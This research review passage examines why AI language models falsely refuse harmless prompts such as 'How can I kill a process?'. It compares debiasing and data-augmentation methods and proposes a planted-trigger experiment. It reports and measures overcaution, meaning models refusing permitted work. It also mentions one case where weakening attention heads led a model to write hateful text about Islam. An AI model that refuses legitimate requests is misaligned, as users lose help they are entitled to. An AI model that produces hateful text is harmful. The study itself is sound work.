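Semantic Routing Calibration, from Wang and colleagues, needs no training. It adjusts attention heads, the separate attention units within each layer. The researchers compared 30 pairs of questions such as "How can I kill a process?" and "How can I kill someone?" and picked the heads that attended much more to the harmless noun than to the harmful one. They believe these heads wrongly link harmless nouns with refusing. When the start of a response leans toward a refusal, the method weakens these heads for the first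 token. For later tokens, it blends in scores from the original model running with a safety prompt. In one example, the original model objected to a request, but weakening the heads without blending led it to write a hateful passage about Islam. Adding the blending restored the objection.

The table shows two models per method and gives each model one result for each kind of error. Results are percentages, and higher is better in every column.

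| Method and model | Hard OR-Bench prompts answered, SFT | Answered, new method | Safe responses to harmful prompts, SFT | Safe responses, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCR, Qwen2.5-7B | 34 | 71 | 95 | 94 |
| DCR, Llama-3-8B | 59 | 85 | 93 | 91 |
| GOAL, Llama-2-7B | 66 | 77 | 98 | 99 |
| GOAL, Gemma-7B | 58 | 70 | 98 | 99 |
| Routing calibration, Qwen2.5-7B | 34 | 87 | 95 | 92 |
| Routing calibration, Llama-3-8B | 59 | 86 | 93 | 90 |

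GOAL's gains look smaller partly because its SFT baseline was trained on borderline prompts, while the other baselines were not. Human judges who did not know which method produced each response counted refusals on 21.5% of 200 harmless prompts after SFT and 10.0% after GOAL. DCR lowered Llama-3-8B's score on OpenBookQA, a test of science knowledge, from 45% to 39%.

### Where the diagnoses match shortcut learning

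Wang and colleagues attribute false refusals to verbs that occur mostly beside refusals in the training data, which is shortcut learning. Chen and colleagues' account resembles gradient starvation, in which many examples that push the model's weights in the same direction outweigh the exceptions. They also observed that harmful and borderline prompts look distinct in the middle layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat but overlap in later ones. That would fit a model that represents the difference between the two kinds of prompt but doesn't use it, although the evidence is a visual comparison of two-dimensional plots.

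Lu and colleagues argue that the cause lies earlier, because the model already treats harmful prompts and their harmless lookalikes as similar after pretraining. In that case, refusals would spread to the lookalikes even if no word in the safety data were a misleading cue.

One of their baselines bears on the disagreement because it tried the fix that follows from the shortcut explanation, adding XSTest's safe prompts, with helpful answers, to the SFT data. The share of hard OR-Bench prompts answered rose from 34% to 53% on Qwen2.5-7B, stayed at 59% on Llama-3-8B, and fell from 72% to 69% on Qwen2.5-1.5B. More surprisingly, the three models still refused 16% to 26% of the XSTest prompts even after training on them. XSTest has only 250 safe prompts and the rest of the data had 21,000 examples, so these exceptions may have had too little weight. Reweighting addresses that problem. Weights usually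 lose their effect because a model has memorized the exceptions, and these models clearly had not.

### Documented explanations

The clearest published reason for avoiding one of these methods is safety. Chen and colleagues decided against giving less weight to gradients from harmful examples because those gradients teach the model what to refuse. Their experiment with lower weights supports this concern, at least for weights that depend only on the label.

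There is also good evidence that adding borderline data gives most of the benefit of the newer methods. The original Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 26% of hard OR-Bench prompts. Ordinary SFT on Chen and colleagues' data mix, which was one fifth borderline prompts, raised this to 66%, and GOAL raised it to 77%. In a similar comparison on Qwen2.5-7B, Wang and colleagues replaced some general training data with OR-Bench prompts, and the score rose from 34% to 76%, compared with 87% for routing calibration. In both cases, ordinary training on data that included borderline prompts achieved nearly four fifths of the newer method's gain.

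This evidence is limited because the added prompts came from the same benchmark as the test prompts, which gives the added data an advantage, and because Wang and colleagues gave no safety score for their comparison. SFT on the same mix also lowered Gemma-7B's score from 62% to 58%, so the gain was not universal.

Another explanation is that debiasing research and refusal training have had little contact. According to Chen and colleagues, researchers have rarely analyzed false refusals as a shift in a decision boundary, even though they fit the pattern that imbalanced training data causes in classifiers.

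Lu and colleagues also note that a model that writes sequences is harder to analyze than one that predicts a single label, and they simplify by studying only the first token. This difficulty does not rule the methods out, since Shen and colleagues had already used a product of experts in a reward model for text in 2023. It may have discouraged researchers from trying them, but that is an inference.

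Mathew mentions another drawback, the overhead of training a separate shortcut-only model. This is a poor explanation for why refusal training rarely used these methods, because a model that sees only trigger words can be tiny and a developer needs to compute its probabilities only once. GOAL's developers accepted having to compute a separate gradient for each harmful example before training starts.

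### Explanations that rest on inference

Language models have made counterexamples easy to produce. Researchers on NLI compared methods on fixed datasets such as MultiNLI, where changing the training data would have spoiled the comparison. Chatbot developers have no such constraint and can ask a model for thousands of borderline prompts, as FalseReject and OR-Bench did. This is probably the strongest of the inferred explanations, but some earlier researchers could also add data. Dixon and colleagues added easily obtained, unlabeled Wikipedia passages to a toxicity dataset in 2017, before most of the debiasing methods existed.

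A lack of group labels is a less convincing explanation. Refusal data has no standard labels like the identity annotations in CivilComments, but Chen and colleagues sorted their training prompts into harmful, harmless and borderline, which is most of what group DRO needs. Just Train Twice needs no group labels for its training data.

Developers also publish little about their training, so Röttger and colleagues could not test their explanation of false refusals. Meta described its search for a good data mix but did not release the data. This secrecy can explain why few publications report using these methods, but not why developers would rarely use them, since a company could have tried group DRO without publishing the result.

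Another possible reason is that developers think of safety as one overall trade-off between refusing and answering, so they have no reason to look for a neglected group. Llama 3 is a partial exception, since Meta used different shares of borderline data for different areas of risk.

Finally, robust methods did not consistently beat simple balancing. Balancing the labels matched group DRO on toxic comments, though group DRO did far better than fixed group weights on MultiNLI. These results could reasonably have led someone to balance the data instead, but it is unclear whether anyone in refusal training did so for that reason.

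The most likely causes seem to be that data was easy to get and that the two fields were largely separate. Adding prompts requires no new training code and usually works, so few developers had a reason to try debiasing methods and run into the technical obstacles.

### A test with a planted trigger

None of this shows whether the older methods would have worked better. Researchers could test this by planting a trigger of known strength in a safety dataset. They could adapt the design that Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) used in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*. Wang's team generated profiles of 20,000 invented people. With probability $\rho$, a person's surname determined an attribute, such as birth city; otherwise, the attribute was random. The team trained small language models on some of the profiles, then fine-tuned them to answer questions about known people and to reply "I don't know"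 about unknown ones.

As $\rho$ rose from 0 to 0.9, the models answered fewer questions about known people correctly and said "I don't know" less often about unknown people. Increasing model size from 100 million to 1 billion parameters did not help. The researchers had matched the names of unknown people to those of known people so that names could not become a cue for refusing.

An appendix describes a cue closer to a refusal trigger. The researchers varied how often questions about the professions of unknown people used one fixed wording, while questions about known people used a random mix of wordings. A stronger link between the fixed wording and "I don't know" again lowered both accuracy on known people and the refusal rate on unknown people. That could happen if the models had partly learned to refuse based on the wording instead of on whether the person was unfamiliar.

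The study aimed to measure the damage from such cues, not to compare remedies. To compare them, researchers could collect 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts and insert a phrase unrelated to harm, such as "before lunch", into some of them. A harmful prompt would contain the phrase with probability $(1+\rho)/2$ and a harmless one with probability $(1-\rho)/2$. At $\rho = 0$ the phrase would not help predict harm. At $\rho = 0.9$ it would appear in about 950 harmful prompts and 50 harmless ones, and refusing whenever it appeared would be right about 95% of the time.

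Since the phrase is neutral, its correct effect on refusing is zero. Researchers could add it to a test prompt that lacks it and measure the change in the log-odds of refusing. A model that relied on the phrase alone would change by

$$2 \log \frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho},$$

which is 5.9 at $\rho = 0.9$.

A fair comparison would give each method the same amount of extra data (for example, 400 human-checked prompts), the same validation set and the same number of tuning runs.

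| Method | Use of the 400 extra prompts | Treatment of the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | same mix as the original data | none |
| Added borderline data | 200 harmless with the trigger, 200 harmful without it | more exceptions |
| Reweighting | same mix as the original data | fixed weights from a shortcut-only model |
| Product of experts | same mix as the original data | ensemble with the same shortcut-only model |
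| Group DRO | same mix as the original data | adaptive weights on four groups |

The arithmetic for $\rho = 0.9$ suggests that the outcome is not obvious. Adding the borderline data would lower the share of harmful prompts among those with the trigger from 95% to 79%, so the trigger would still predict harm. Reweighting would lower the share to 50% by weight, but the 1,200 prompts with the trigger would have an effective sample size of only 228. Balancing the data completely with new prompts would take 1,800 of them. Repeating the comparison with budgets of 100, 400 and 1,800 would show how scarce borderline data must be before the other methods are worthwhile. A further run could combine added data with reweighting.

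Testing five methods at four values of $\rho$ with five random seeds would take 100 training runs at each budget, which is feasible with a small open model. The researchers should sample several responses to each test prompt and report false refusals and unsafe compliance separately for the four groups. If added data did as well as the other methods at every value of $\rho$ and every budget, developers lost nothing by not using those methods. If group DRO or reweighting did better at the smallest budget, that method would suit languages and topics for which few people can write or check borderline prompts.

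One variation would have the model write a marker for refusing or answering before each response. If the product of experts worked with the marker but not without it, text output would be an obstacle to the method. A second variation would use a real trigger such as "kill" equally often in harmful and harmless prompts. The word alone would then no longer predict harm, so if false refusals continued, similarity from pretraining would explain them better than a shortcut in the safety data.
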